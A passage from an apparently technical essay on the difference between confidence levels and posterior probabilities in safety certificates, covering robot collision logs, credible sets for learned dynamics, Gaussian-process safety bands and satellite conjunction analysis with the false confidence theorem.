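Defenders of the ordinary reading know that the true value doesn't vary, and they apply the probability to the claim made about it. Each possible sample leads to a claim of the form "the value lies between A and B", and 95% of these claims are true. Running the study amounts to drawing one of them at random, so, they argue, the claim drawn has a 95% probability of being true. It is like a scratch card from a batch in which 95% of the cards win, except that nobody can ever check whether it won.

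Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, made a similar case for researchers who had endorsed the 95% reading in a survey. They suggested that "95% confident" is shorthand for saying that the statement was drawn at random from a population of statements, 95% of which are accurate, and that there is no other basis for judging it. This is a fair account of what many careful people mean, and it includes the third premise explicitly.

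The second half is wrong because an interval comes with the data that produced it, whereas nothing on a scratch card bears on whether it wins. If cards with a blue edge won only 5% of the time, nobody holding one would quote the win rate for the whole batch. The gap between the bubbles gives the same kind of information about an interval, as does the disagreement between left and right turns. Morey and colleagues reply to Miller and Ulrich that such relevant subsets are common and provide the other basis that the shorthand denies.

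Miller and Ulrich also said, more cautiously, that if the current sample is one of the 95% in which the sample mean is relatively close to the true mean, then the true mean lies in the interval. This is correct, but a line of algebra shows that "relatively close" means "close enough for the interval to contain the true mean". So they are saying only that the interval contains the true mean if it contains the true mean, and that this happens in 95% of samples.

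Some distinguished textbooks supported this misreading. In the second edition of his textbook, the statistician Morris DeGroot described an unknown mean as lying in an observed interval "with confidence 0.95". The fourth edition, co-written with Mark Schervish, no longer has the sentence. Morey and colleagues found that it instead warns students against this reading and explains that other information in the data may show the estimate to be better or worse than the sampling distribution suggests.

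The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives a blunter defence in Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation*. He argues that because an interval can't be computed without data, it is absurd to call it useless once the data are in. He considers it common sense to let a method's long-run success rate support belief in its latest result, as people do with roulette and pregnancy tests. He also complains that Morey and colleagues quote Neyman's denial without its context.

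The context of Neyman's statement doesn't help Schimmack much. Neyman compared the statistician to the owner of a gambling bank who wins with the same probability however the gamblers bet. The owner can rely on that rate over a long series of games. But learning that the ball has stopped at number 1 doesn't help the owner work out how the gamblers had bet, and in the same way the statistician can't work out the true value from the calculated limits. The long-run rate is a good reason to use the method, which is most of what Schimmack wants to say, but it is not the probability that the limits just calculated contain the true value.

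Pregnancy tests show the problem more clearly than roulette does. If a test that is right 99.9% of the time is given to a group in which only 1 in 10,000 people is pregnant, about ten of every eleven positive results are wrong. Schimmack makes a stronger argument when he says that Bayesian intervals depend on prior assumptions, which analysts can choose to get the result they want. That is a reason to be careful with priors, but it doesn't make a success rate a posterior probability.

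### The reference-class problem

These exchanges reflect an old difficulty in applying frequencies to single cases. Morey and colleagues illustrate it with an example adapted from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, in which someone wants to know the probability that Jane, an African-American woman, will die of cancer. The rate differs among women, African-Americans, and African-American women, and grouping her by job or town gives still other rates. The narrowest group contains only Jane, who will either die of cancer or not.

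An observed interval belongs to the series of all intervals from its procedure, the series of those from similar-looking samples, and many others, each with its own success rate. Morey and colleagues replace the word "probability" with a nonsense word to show that the problem doesn't depend on what "probability" means. They call an interval "95% bunky" if it comes from a series in which 95% succeed. The t interval from 0.1 to 0.4 is then both 95% bunky and 99.8% bunky. No definition of "bunky" can fix this, because the problem comes from assigning one series' success rate to an interval that belongs to several.

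Neyman's contemporary Egon Pearson saw no inconsistency in such results. He wrote in 1939 that each confidence level belongs to the use of a particular rule, and that people feel they need a single level only when they attach it to the interval instead of the rule.

Always using the narrowest group available works for the submarine. The gap has the same distribution wherever the submarine is, so by itself it gives no information about position, but it determines how accurate the midpoint is. Statisticians call such a feature an ancillary statistic, and grouping the observations by it provides a natural place to stop narrowing. Most problems don't have such an obvious stopping point. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* contains a recollection of Neyman, by then retired at Berkeley, saying in the 1970s that this sort of conditioning was essentially impossible to define correctly.

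For the thousand clean runs, the first step in narrowing the group already produces a success rate that the developer can't determine. The narrowest group consists of all the clean logs, which share a single set, so its success rate is either 100% or zero, depending on the number the developer is trying to find.

### Epistemic confidence

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Epistemic confidence in the observed confidence interval*, accept all of this and ask when the 95% does apply to the interval actually observed. They call such confidence "epistemic" and test for it with bets. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that is certain to make money from someone whose odds are inconsistent. The paper uses a market version of this idea, in which outsiders may look for information that the quoted odds leave unused.

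In the submarine problem, suppose someone will buy or sell, for 50 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the bubble-to-bubble interval contains the hatch. The outsider can profit by waiting to see the bubbles. When they are half a metre apart, he sells a ticket and keeps about 45 pence of the 50 on average. When they are more than 5 metres apart, he buys one and is certain to gain 50 pence. He cannot profit this way from the middle-half interval, because it contains the hatch 50% of the time whatever the gap between the bubbles. On this account, 50 pence is a fair price for a ticket on that interval after the bubbles have appeared as well as before, and showing this requires no prior.

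Lee (2025), in *Epistemic Confidence Statement via Extended Likelihood*, builds the result into a general theory. Let u be 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't. Before the data, u is random and equals 1 with probability 95%. Afterwards u is a fixed number that nobody can observe, much like an unknown parameter. Statisticians already have a measure for how well the data support each value of a fixed unknown, called the likelihood. Lee extends it to quantities such as u and gets 0.95 as the value for u = 1. The defining condition is

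C( θ ∈ set obtained ) = Pr( θ ∈ C(D) | θ ),

where θ is the unknown quantity and C( ) on the left stands for confidence in the observed set. The left side concerns this set and the right side concerns the procedure.

Lee insists that the confidence on the left is not a probability, and notes that it doesn't obey Bayes' rule. Developers therefore have no justification for revising it when they get new evidence about the robot, or for combining it with other probabilities in a risk calculation, though they usually want the figure for such purposes. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about conformal prediction. They regard a coverage guarantee as a good final check before an output is released, but a poor substitute for a predictive distribution if later stages of a system will update it or carry it over to new conditions.

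The condition also fails for the sets that verifiers use. Lee's basic derivation assumes a continuous measurement, for which the right side can be the same for every θ. Collision counts are whole numbers, so the coverage of the one-sided bound from 1,000 runs varies from robot to robot, leaving no single value to transfer to the left side.

Dividing δ over many transitions and using Hoeffding's inequality move the sets' actual coverage even further from the stated level. An extreme example is Hoeffding's 95% upper bound on the collision rate after a thousand runs without a collision, which is 3.87%. A robot that collides in 4% of runs would complete a thousand without a collision about twice in a billion billion attempts. *Coherent frequentism* defends using coverage as betting odds in suitable cases, but it excludes intervals that are pathological, that ignore pertinent information, or that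 are highly conservative, as most confidence sets for learned dynamics are by design.

### When the third premise holds

The confidence level does carry over for someone who hasn't seen the log or the set. A manager who knows only that the team ran a 95% procedure this morning can reasonably treat the result as one draw from a series that succeeds 95% of the time, and would be right to accept odds of 19 to 1 that the set contains the true dynamics. This changes when the manager opens the report and can compare the set with everything else that is known.

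The confidence level can also be the probability that the interval contains the true value after the data are in. Suppose a single measurement has a normally distributed error of known size, and there is no other information about the quantity being measured. The 95% interval has the same width every time, and no measured value gives more reason than another to doubt it. A Bayesian who treats all values of the quantity as equally plausible beforehand arrives at the same interval and gives it a 95% probability of containing the true value. Much of the intuition that the confidence level carries over probably comes from this case, which textbooks use to introduce confidence intervals.

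The certificate for a thousand clean runs passes part of the test. For any group of logs, there is some possible robot for which the set contains the true value at least 95% of the time, because every set the rule can return contains the true value if the robot is safe enough. The log alone therefore gives the developer no reason to distrust the set. Any reason must come from other knowledge, which developers nearly always have from simulations, earlier versions of the robot or the manufacturer's data on its parts.

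Suppose an engineer knows that the brakes alone cause a collision in at least 0.4% of runs. The robot then has at most a 1.8% chance of producing a clean log, but if it does, the set from 0 to 0.299% certainly excludes the true collision rate. The engineer can tell that the set is wrong, but a colleague who doesn't know about the brakes sees only a valid 95% certificate.

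## Credible sets and what a probability that the model is correct requires

A confidence procedure uses only the log, so the engineer's knowledge about the brakes cannot change its 95% confidence level. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the log and gives a probability that the true model lies in the resulting set. To get this probability, the developer has to specify how plausible each candidate model was before the test.

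### Prior, posterior and credible set

The prior is a probability distribution over candidate models that expresses what someone knows or assumes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

posterior(P | D) = Pr(D | P) · prior(P) / Pr(D).

Here Pr(D | P), the likelihood, is the probability of the log D if P is the true model. Pr(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. A candidate model gains probability if its likelihood is higher than Pr(D).

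A credible set with level 1 − δ is any set of models to which the posterior gives a probability of at least 1 − δ. Many sets qualify, so for a single unknown probability, one can cut a probability of δ/2 from each end of the posterior, take the shortest interval, or use an interval from zero to an upper limit, which suits a collision probability. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, describe the ends of a credible interval as fixed and the true value as having a distribution that represents someone's uncertainty about it.

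The posterior also assigns a probability to sets built by other methods. A developer can take a confidence set from a verifier, choose a prior, and calculate the probability that the model is correct, which is the posterior probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities.

### The two guarantees side by side

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, apply both approaches to the worst-case method for decision processes. They work with rewards instead of collisions, so their safety figure is a lower bound on what a policy earns. Let v̂ be the worst-case value of a policy π over the set, and v(P∗) its value under the true transition probabilities. For a set built with Hoeffding's inequality, they prove

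ℙ_D [ v̂ ≤ v(P∗) for every policy π | P∗ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and for a credible set,

ℙ_P∗ [ v̂ ≤ v(P∗) for every policy π | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The subscript shows what varies, and the symbol after the bar shows what stays fixed. The first line is a probability before the data are seen, and the second is a probability after the data are seen, calculated from the posterior. Both lines have the same inequality between the values and the same 1 − δ, so readers cannot tell which probability a report is using if it prints only "with probability 1 − δ".

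Petrik and Russell explain the difference in a remark, but soon afterwards they use the word "safe" inconsistently. They define a safe estimate by the second kind of guarantee, and their theorem about the Hoeffding set concludes that its estimate is safe. This doesn't follow under their definition, because the proof uses no prior. The theorem is correct if it means that the estimate is safe for at least a share 1 − δ of logs.

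### A credible set for three states

Their worked example has three states and one action. The log contains ten transitions from the first state: three back to itself, two to the second state and five to the third. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Its parameters are (1, 1, 1), which makes all combinations of three probabilities that add up to 1 equally plausible.

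Updating a Dirichlet prior only requires adding the counts to the parameters. The posterior is therefore Dirichlet (4, 3, 6), with mean p̄ = (4/13, 3/13, 6/13), or about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The credible set contains every distribution p whose distance from p̄, the sum of the absolute differences between the three probabilities, is at most ψ. The method chooses the smallest ψ for which

Pr( distance between the true p and p̄ > ψ | D ) < δ / (S·A),

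where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The division by S·A is the union bound again, this time applied to posterior probabilities. There is no formula for ψ in general, so the program draws many distributions from the posterior, sorts them by their distance from p̄, and reads off the radius.

For a 90% level, ψ is about 0.6. The Hoeffding set in the same paper has radius √( (2/n)·ln(S·A·2^S/δ) ), which is 1.05 here. The maximum distance between two distributions is 2. ψ is smaller partly because of the prior and partly because it is computed from the exact likelihood instead of an inequality that must hold for every possible distribution.

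Petrik and Russell then drop the requirement that the set contain the true model. The verifier's figure can be right even when the set excludes the true model, because an error in the transition probabilities may be harmless or make the figure too pessimistic. Their second method builds a smaller set that need only give a correct bound for the policy the verifier recommends. In a test with one decision and five possible next states, they generated 200 logs of each size and aimed for a 95% level. The Hoeffding and credible sets never led to an overestimate, and the smaller set did so about 5% of the time, as intended. Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the same prior that the method used, which is the most favourable case for a Bayesian method.

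A developer who mainly wants to know whether ε holds can therefore use the posterior directly. For each model drawn from the posterior, the verifier calculates the collision probability under the chosen policy. The share of draws in which this is at most ε estimates the posterior probability that ε holds, which is never lower than the posterior probability that the model set contains the true model.

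### Credible sets in a safety filter

More recently, Leung and Paré (2025) applied credible sets to machines with continuous motion in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. They describe each system by how its parts store, exchange and lose energy. They assume that the friction and the connections between the parts are known from the design, and they learn from data how the stored energy depends on position and momentum.

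Let Θ be the collection of candidate models and π( · | D) the posterior. A credible model set is a subset Θ_η with

π( Θ_η | D ) ≥ 1 − η.

A safety filter then changes each command from an ordinary controller as little as possible while meeting a condition that keeps the system in a safe region under every model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the system stays safe, so the posterior probability of staying safe is at least 1 − η. Leung and Paré use one credible set for the stored energy and another for the direction in which the system moves, and add the two allowed failure probabilities. With 5% for each, the posterior probability of staying safe is at least 90%.

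They tested the method on a simulated mass on a spring, repeating the training with new measurement noise each time and counting how often the filtered system left the safe region. Violations became rarer with more training data and more common with larger allowances. Because the spring was the same in every repetition and only the data varied, the test measures coverage, not the posterior probability that the theorem concerns. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the violation rate for one particular spring will stay below 10%.

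### The thousand clean runs under three priors

A Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a robot's unknown collision probability p. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the robot collides in k of n logged runs, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). After 1,000 runs without a collision, the posterior is Beta(a, b + 1000).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The posterior probability that p is below 0.003 is then

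1 − 0.997^1001 = 95.1%.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a standard default named after the Harold Jeffreys whose theory Neyman acknowledged. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, and gives 98.6%. The third prior, Beta(2, 100), has a mean of about 2%. A developer who began with a uniform prior would arrive at it after 100 runs of an earlier version of the robot with one collision, if both versions have the same collision probability. It gives

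1 − 0.997^1101 − 1101 × 0.003 × 0.997^1100 = 84.2%.

| Prior | Probability that p < 0.3% before the log | After the log | 95% credible upper limit for p | Resulting bound for a mission of ten manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.3% | 95.1% | 0.299% | 2.9% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 3.5% | 98.6% | 0.192% | 1.9% |
| Beta(2, 100) | 3.7% | 84.2% | 0.430% | 4.2% |

The last two priors give almost the same probability to p < 0.3% before the log, but very different probabilities after it. The log practically rules out collision rates of 1% or more, since a robot with such a rate would produce a clean log at most 0.004% of the time. The result therefore depends on how the prior divides its weight among lower rates. The Jeffreys prior gives 2.0% to values below 0.1% and 1.4% to values between 0.3% and 0.6%. Beta(2, 100) gives them 0.5% and 8.6%, respectively. A developer who starts from Beta(2,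 100) thinks that slightly unsafe robots are much more common than very safe ones, and a thousand runs are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

The confidence level is 95% in every row, because its calculation never uses a prior.

The confidence level and the posterior probability agree in the first row because the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is exactly the posterior limit for a prior with density proportional to 1/(1 − p), which is nearly flat where p is small. This agreement doesn't make the confidence level a posterior probability. The lower end corresponds to a different prior, with density proportional to 1/p, so the two ends of an ordinary interval don't come from a single state of belief. The uniform prior also does more than express a lack of knowledge. It is a strong claim about a robot, because it gives a 50% chance that the robot collides in more than half of its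 runs.

Background knowledge can change the answer much more than the choice between these three priors. The engineer who knows that the brakes alone cause collisions in at least 0.4% of runs has a prior with no weight below 0.4%, so the posterior probability that p < 0.3% is zero. For the robot whose left and right turns gave disjoint intervals, the posterior probability that both intervals are right is at least 95% with separate uniform priors for the two turns, but zero with a prior that makes the two slip probabilities equal.

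### When the two readings agree

With enough informative data, the choice of prior usually stops mattering. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the assumed form of the model is right and the prior doesn't exclude the truth, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the usual estimate from the data. Its width matches the estimate's spread over repeated samples. A 95% credible interval and a 95% confidence interval then have almost the same endpoints, so the probability that the confidence interval obtained contains the truth is close to 95%.

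Haußmann and colleagues illustrate this with an event of probability 0.35 and a Beta(2, 2) prior. After one observation, the posterior still looks much like the prior, but after 10,000 it is practically indistinguishable from the bell curve.

Collisions are harder because the number of collisions matters, not the number of runs. The table gives the 95% upper limit for p from the one-sided confidence procedure and under each of the three priors.

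| Log | Confidence bound | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(½, ½) | Beta(2, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 collisions in 100,000 runs | 0.118% | 0.118% | 0.118% | 0.119% |
| 0 collisions in 1,000 runs | 0.299% | 0.299% | 0.192% | 0.430% |
| 0 collisions in 100,000 runs | 0.0030% | 0.0030% | 0.0019% | 0.0047% |

After 100 collisions, the four methods' limits agree to within about 1%. With no collisions, the highest limit is more than twice the lowest. That ratio stays the same even with 100 times as many runs, because every limit is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

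Bochkina and Green (2012), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, explain why. The usual theorem assumes that the true value lies inside the range of possible values, but a probability of zero lies on its edge. There the posterior approaches a Gamma distribution instead of a bell curve, and its shape depends on how the prior behaves near the edge. For a prior proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, the shape parameter is a, which is 1, ½ and 2 for the three priors here. The limits after n clean runs are therefore about 3.0/n, 1.9/n and 4.7/n.

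No real robot has a collision probability of exactly zero, but if the probability is far below 1/n, a log of n runs will almost certainly contain no collisions, and the posterior will behave as it would at zero. For a hazard that occurs once in a million runs, collecting the 100 events that made the priors agree would take about 100 million runs. Developers want hazards to be this rare, so a successful safety programme tends to produce the logs for which the posterior depends most on the prior.

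A large log doesn't guarantee agreement in a learned model either. The Mars rover model from the first section has more than nine million transitions, so many of them may occur only a few times or never, even in a log of millions of steps. For those transitions, the posterior still depends on the prior.

### What the confidence level guarantees on average

Although the confidence level can differ from the posterior probability for any one log, it limits how bad the posterior probabilities can be on average. Choose any prior. Suppose nature draws a true model P∗ from this prior and then a log D from a system that follows P∗. Let r(D) be the posterior probability, given the log, that the confidence set misses the true model:

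r(D) = Pr( P∗ ∉ C(D) | D ).

The overall probability of a miss can be calculated by averaging over logs or over models, and both must give the same answer:

E[ r(D) ] = Pr( P∗ ∉ C(D) ) = E[ Pr( P∗ ∉ C(D) | P∗ ) ] ≤ δ.

The last step holds because the procedure misses each possible true model with probability at most δ, so the average over models is also at most δ. The posterior probability of a miss is therefore at most δ on average over logs, whatever the prior is. This supports the manager's view, before opening the report, that the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the truth.

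For a particular log the average is not enough, but Markov's inequality limits the number of bad logs. If a quantity can't be negative and its average is at most δ, it can reach a value t in at most a share δ/t of cases, because otherwise these cases alone would push the average above δ. Hence

Pr( r(D) ≥ t ) ≤ δ/t.

With δ = 5%, at most 10% of logs give the set a 50% or greater chance of being wrong, and at most 5% make it certain to be wrong. The engineer with the bad brakes has a log from the second group. This is consistent with the guarantee because a robot with bad brakes rarely produces a clean log.

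The prior Beta(2, 100) gives a milder example. A developer with this prior should expect a clean log only 0.83% of the time (101 × 100 / (1101 × 1100)). After a clean log, the probability that p is at least 0.3% is 15.8%. Clean logs therefore add only 0.13 percentage points to the average probability of a miss, well below the 5% limit.

At a stricter confidence level, with δ = 0.05%, the inequality implies that the posterior probability of a miss is 5% or more for at most 1% of logs. The intervals become only moderately wider.

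The shares in this argument are of the logs that the prior predicts, so bad logs may be more common if the prior is far from reality. A developer who issues certificates only after clean logs also doesn't see an average selection of logs, which matters a good deal when the certified systems come from a population with many unsafe systems.

Conversely, if a set has a posterior probability of 95% for every log, its coverage averaged over the prior is 95%. Haußmann and colleagues call this prior-averaged coverage and warn that it differs from coverage for each true value. For example, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% credible limit of 0.192% after a clean log. A robot that collides in 0.2% of runs produces a clean log 13.5% of the time, and the limit is then too low. For this robot, the limit fails more than twice as often as a 95% confidence procedure would allow.

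### The structure of the model

Like the confidence level, all these posterior probabilities assume that runs are independent and have the same collision probability, and that this probability will also apply in service. The log is not enough to confirm all of these assumptions. If the robot slips on wet floors and the developer tested it only on dry ones, the posterior may be very accurate for dry floors and still be wrong about how often the robot will collide in service. Haußmann and colleagues point out that even infinite data would not remove errors caused by a wrong form of model or by a change in conditions after training.

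The same applies to a learned transition model. Its posterior assigns probability to candidate sets of transition probabilities for a given list of states. If the next step depends on something the list omits, such as the battery charge, none of the candidates is right, and more data will only narrow the posterior around a wrong one. Leung and Paré's guarantee also depends on the known connections and friction.

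The developer can account for part of this doubt separately. Suppose that after seeing the log, they think there is a 10% chance that the assumptions fail. With a uniform prior, the probability that the assumptions hold and p is below 0.3% is 0.9 × 95.1%, or 85.6%. If the assumptions fail, the collision probability in service could still be below 0.3%, but this calculation doesn't give the probability of that. The overall probability that it is below 0.3% is therefore between 85.6% and 95.6%. The 10% is the developer's judgement and can't be calculated from the log.

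### Credible bands used as if they had guaranteed coverage

People who learn dynamics also make the reverse mistake of using a credible set, whose probability depends on a prior, where a safety proof needs guaranteed coverage. This has happened most visibly with Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. The user specifies how closely the function's values at nearby inputs are related. After some noisy measurements, the posterior gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input x. The band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) looks like a 95% guarantee.

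Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain why a pointwise credible band is not enough for robust control. The real machine is one fixed system, and the engineer designs a controller that works for every function in the band. The safety proof requires the band to contain the machine's true function at all inputs simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise. A ±2σ band doesn't meet this requirement, because its probability of about 95% applies only at a single input and is a posterior probability, not a coverage probability over the measurement noise.

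Theorems do provide bands with the required coverage. They replace the factor 2 with a larger one, and a recent version appears in Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. With slightly simplified symbols, the factor is

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2·ln(d/δ) ),

where K is a matrix of the assumed relationships between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, s describes the noise, and d is the number of state variables. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the assumed relationships. No prior probability appears in the guarantee, but B has to be a valid bound for the real function.

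Programmers have often found such factors too large to be useful. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt, a popular family of methods for tuning machines without trying dangerous settings. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and uses the lower edge of the band to decide which others it may try. Its safety proof requires coverage, but as far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every implementation had replaced the proven factor with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

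They tested the constant 2 on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, which is possible only if the band hardly ever failed for many functions and failed most of the time for others. The average failure rate of 27% would be a poor guide to how often the band fails for any one machine. The setting was demanding, because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band. But the proven factor would have been above 10 for these functions, more than five times the constant.

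They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function with the same constant, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. SafeOpt users can't correct the constant by trial and error, because the method is meant to avoid unsafe trials.

The problem can occur even when constants are chosen carefully. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) analyses a prior closely related to the squared exponential, a common choice for smooth functions. When the data determine the prior's smoothness setting, the credible sets must have poor coverage for some true functions. Enlarging the sets by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size gives reliable coverage for a large class of functions, though not for all.

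Using the proven factor requires a value for B, which is difficult to choose. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently lack a reliable way to derive B from what they know about a machine, and their experiments showed significant safety violations when B was too small. Prajapat and colleagues assume that B is known. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, also assume this and suggest choosing a generous value if in doubt, which slows learning. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data and give statistical guarantees for the estimate.

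Fiedler and colleagues prefer to replace the assumption with one that engineers can check more easily. Their alternative to SafeOpt uses a limit on how fast performance can change with the settings and another on the measurement noise. Physics or a detailed simulation can often supply the first limit. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try next, but no longer uses its band to decide whether that setting is safe. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) also assumes bounded noise and derives a band that holds with certainty under its assumptions, so there is no δ to misread.

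## When posterior probabilities mislead as well

A developer who distrusts confidence levels could instead calculate a posterior probability for every safety claim. Satellite operators have long done something similar, and the results are sometimes misleading.

### Calculating the probability of a collision in orbit

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an operator has to decide whether to move one of them. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, set out the standard calculation behind that decision:

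1. Software fits an orbit to each object's tracking data and predicts its position at closest approach. A covariance matrix describes the likely size and direction of the error.
2. Subtracting one position from the other gives the estimated separation. If the two errors are independent, the sum of the two matrices describes its error.
3. The software projects the separation onto the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion, which removes uncertainty about timing.
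4. It centres a bell curve on the estimated separation and adds up the probability inside a disc of radius R, the combined radius of the two objects.

Let D be the estimated miss distance and S the standard deviation of the error, taken as equal in both directions. If S is much larger than R, the collision probability is approximately

p ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²).

Elkantassi and Davison (2021) point out in *Space Oddity?* that p is a posterior probability. It follows from Bayes' rule if the prior treats every true separation in the plane as equally plausible.

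### Probability dilution

Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the estimated miss distance is 50 metres. The calculated probability then depends on the quality of the tracking data:

| Tracking error S | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1.6 km | 0.002% |

As the error grows, the calculated probability of a hit rises at first. Beyond an error of about 35 metres, it falls, because the bell curve spreads so widely that less of it lies inside the disc. Engineers call this decline probability dilution. It seems to imply that tracking a satellite less accurately can make it safer.

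The arithmetic would be right if the satellite's motion were itself random. Balch and colleagues imagine a tumbling satellite on a collision course whose thruster fires in a random direction. A stronger push would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking data do not, because they don't change the path of either object.

Posterior probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that "collision" loses goes to "no collision". Even when the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of collision cannot exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), where R is the combined radius of the two objects and S is the error. If the error is ten times the combined radius, that limit is 0.5%, and the operator will be at least 99.5% sure of safety whatever the data show. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are typical, because satellites are metres in size and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

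### How often a direct hit looks safe

NASA's conjunction assessment group, CARA, did not take these probabilities at face value. Balch and colleagues report that it monitored every encounter with p above 10⁻⁷ and treated those above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. They also calculated how often p would exceed the higher threshold when two objects were really on a collision course.

For a direct hit, the estimated miss distance consists entirely of tracking error, and exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that p falls below a threshold T is therefore about 2T·S²/R², up to a maximum of 1.

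| S/R | Highest p that can occur | Chance that a direct hit is classed as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 21% |
| above 33.74 | below 0.044% | 0 |

For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the threshold cannot identify any collision course until the tracking error falls below about 170 metres.

A threshold on p is also easy to mistake for an error rate. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit with S/R = 10. Two per cent gave a p below 10⁻⁴, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. An operator who thought this threshold meant a 1-in-10,000 chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate the risk by a factor of 200 in this case.

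The tracking errors in real records are large enough that operators could miss many direct hits. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, applied the same formula to data from three missions between 2021 and 2024. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ one day before closest approach, operators would detect an average of 71% of direct hits for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope.

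### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general property of posterior distributions. Their theorem assumes that the posterior has a density with a finite maximum for almost every data set. Then for any true model P∗, and any α and q between 0 and 1, there is a set A of models that does not contain P∗ and satisfies

Pr( posterior(A | D) ≥ 1 − α | P∗ ) ≥ q.

Some false statement will receive a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of data sets. The same holds for any other percentages below 100.

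To prove this, let η be a number that the posterior density stays below in at least a share q of data sets. In those data sets, a small region around the truth with volume α/η has a posterior probability of at most η × α/η = α. The posterior probability outside the region is therefore at least 1 − α, even though the truth is inside it.

With 1,000 logged runs of a robot and a uniform prior on its collision probability, the posterior density never exceeds 1,001. An interval of width 0.05/1001, or about 0.005 percentage points, therefore never has a posterior probability above 5%. If the true collision probability is 0.5%, the statement "the collision probability is not between 0.4975% and 0.5025%" is false, yet its posterior probability is above 95% for every possible log.

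### The Martin–Liu criterion and overlapping ellipsoids

As a safeguard, Balch and colleagues propose a criterion from the statisticians Martin and Liu. Let Bel(A | D) be the degree of belief that a method assigns to statement A after data D. The method is valid if, for every false A and every α,

Pr( Bel(A | D) ≥ 1 − α | P∗ ) ≤ α.

So a false statement is allowed to receive 95% belief in at most 5% of data sets. The theorem implies that no posterior of the usual kind can meet this requirement for all statements at once.

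A developer can use a confidence set to assign beliefs that rarely favor false statements. Any statement that holds throughout the set gets a belief of 1 − α, and every other statement gets zero. A false statement can get a belief of 1 − α only if the set misses the truth, which happens for at most a share α of data sets. For example, after a thousand runs without a failure, the statement that the failure rate is below 0.3% gets a belief of 95%, while "below 0.2%" and "above 0.2%" both get zero. Because the beliefs in a statement and its negation need not add up to 1, a lack of evidence for danger does not raise the belief in safety.

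For satellites, the confidence sets are ellipsoids around the two predicted positions. The operator moves a satellite whenever the ellipsoids overlap or come within the combined radius of the two objects. This always happens on a collision course if each ellipsoid contains its object, so the rule can miss a collision only when at least one ellipsoid does not. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations has a probability of about 0.11% of not containing its object. If the errors are normal, unbiased and of the stated size, the rule therefore misses at most 0.227% of collision courses, however poor the tracking.

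This approach requires many more manoeuvres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman tried a simplified version with 95% ellipses on records from twelve NASA spacecraft in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. Among encounters affected by dilution, it flagged 335 for action one day ahead, compared with 33 for the usual threshold of 10⁻⁴. A related test assumes a collision and dismisses an encounter only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. Morris and colleagues report that such a test could detect 99.99% of direct hits, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

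The criterion also allows some poor inferences. The engineer who knows about the robot's bad brakes would still have to assign 95% belief to "below 0.3%" after a clean log. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that methods with good error rates can give plainly counterintuitive answers.

### Are the false statements ones that anyone cares about?

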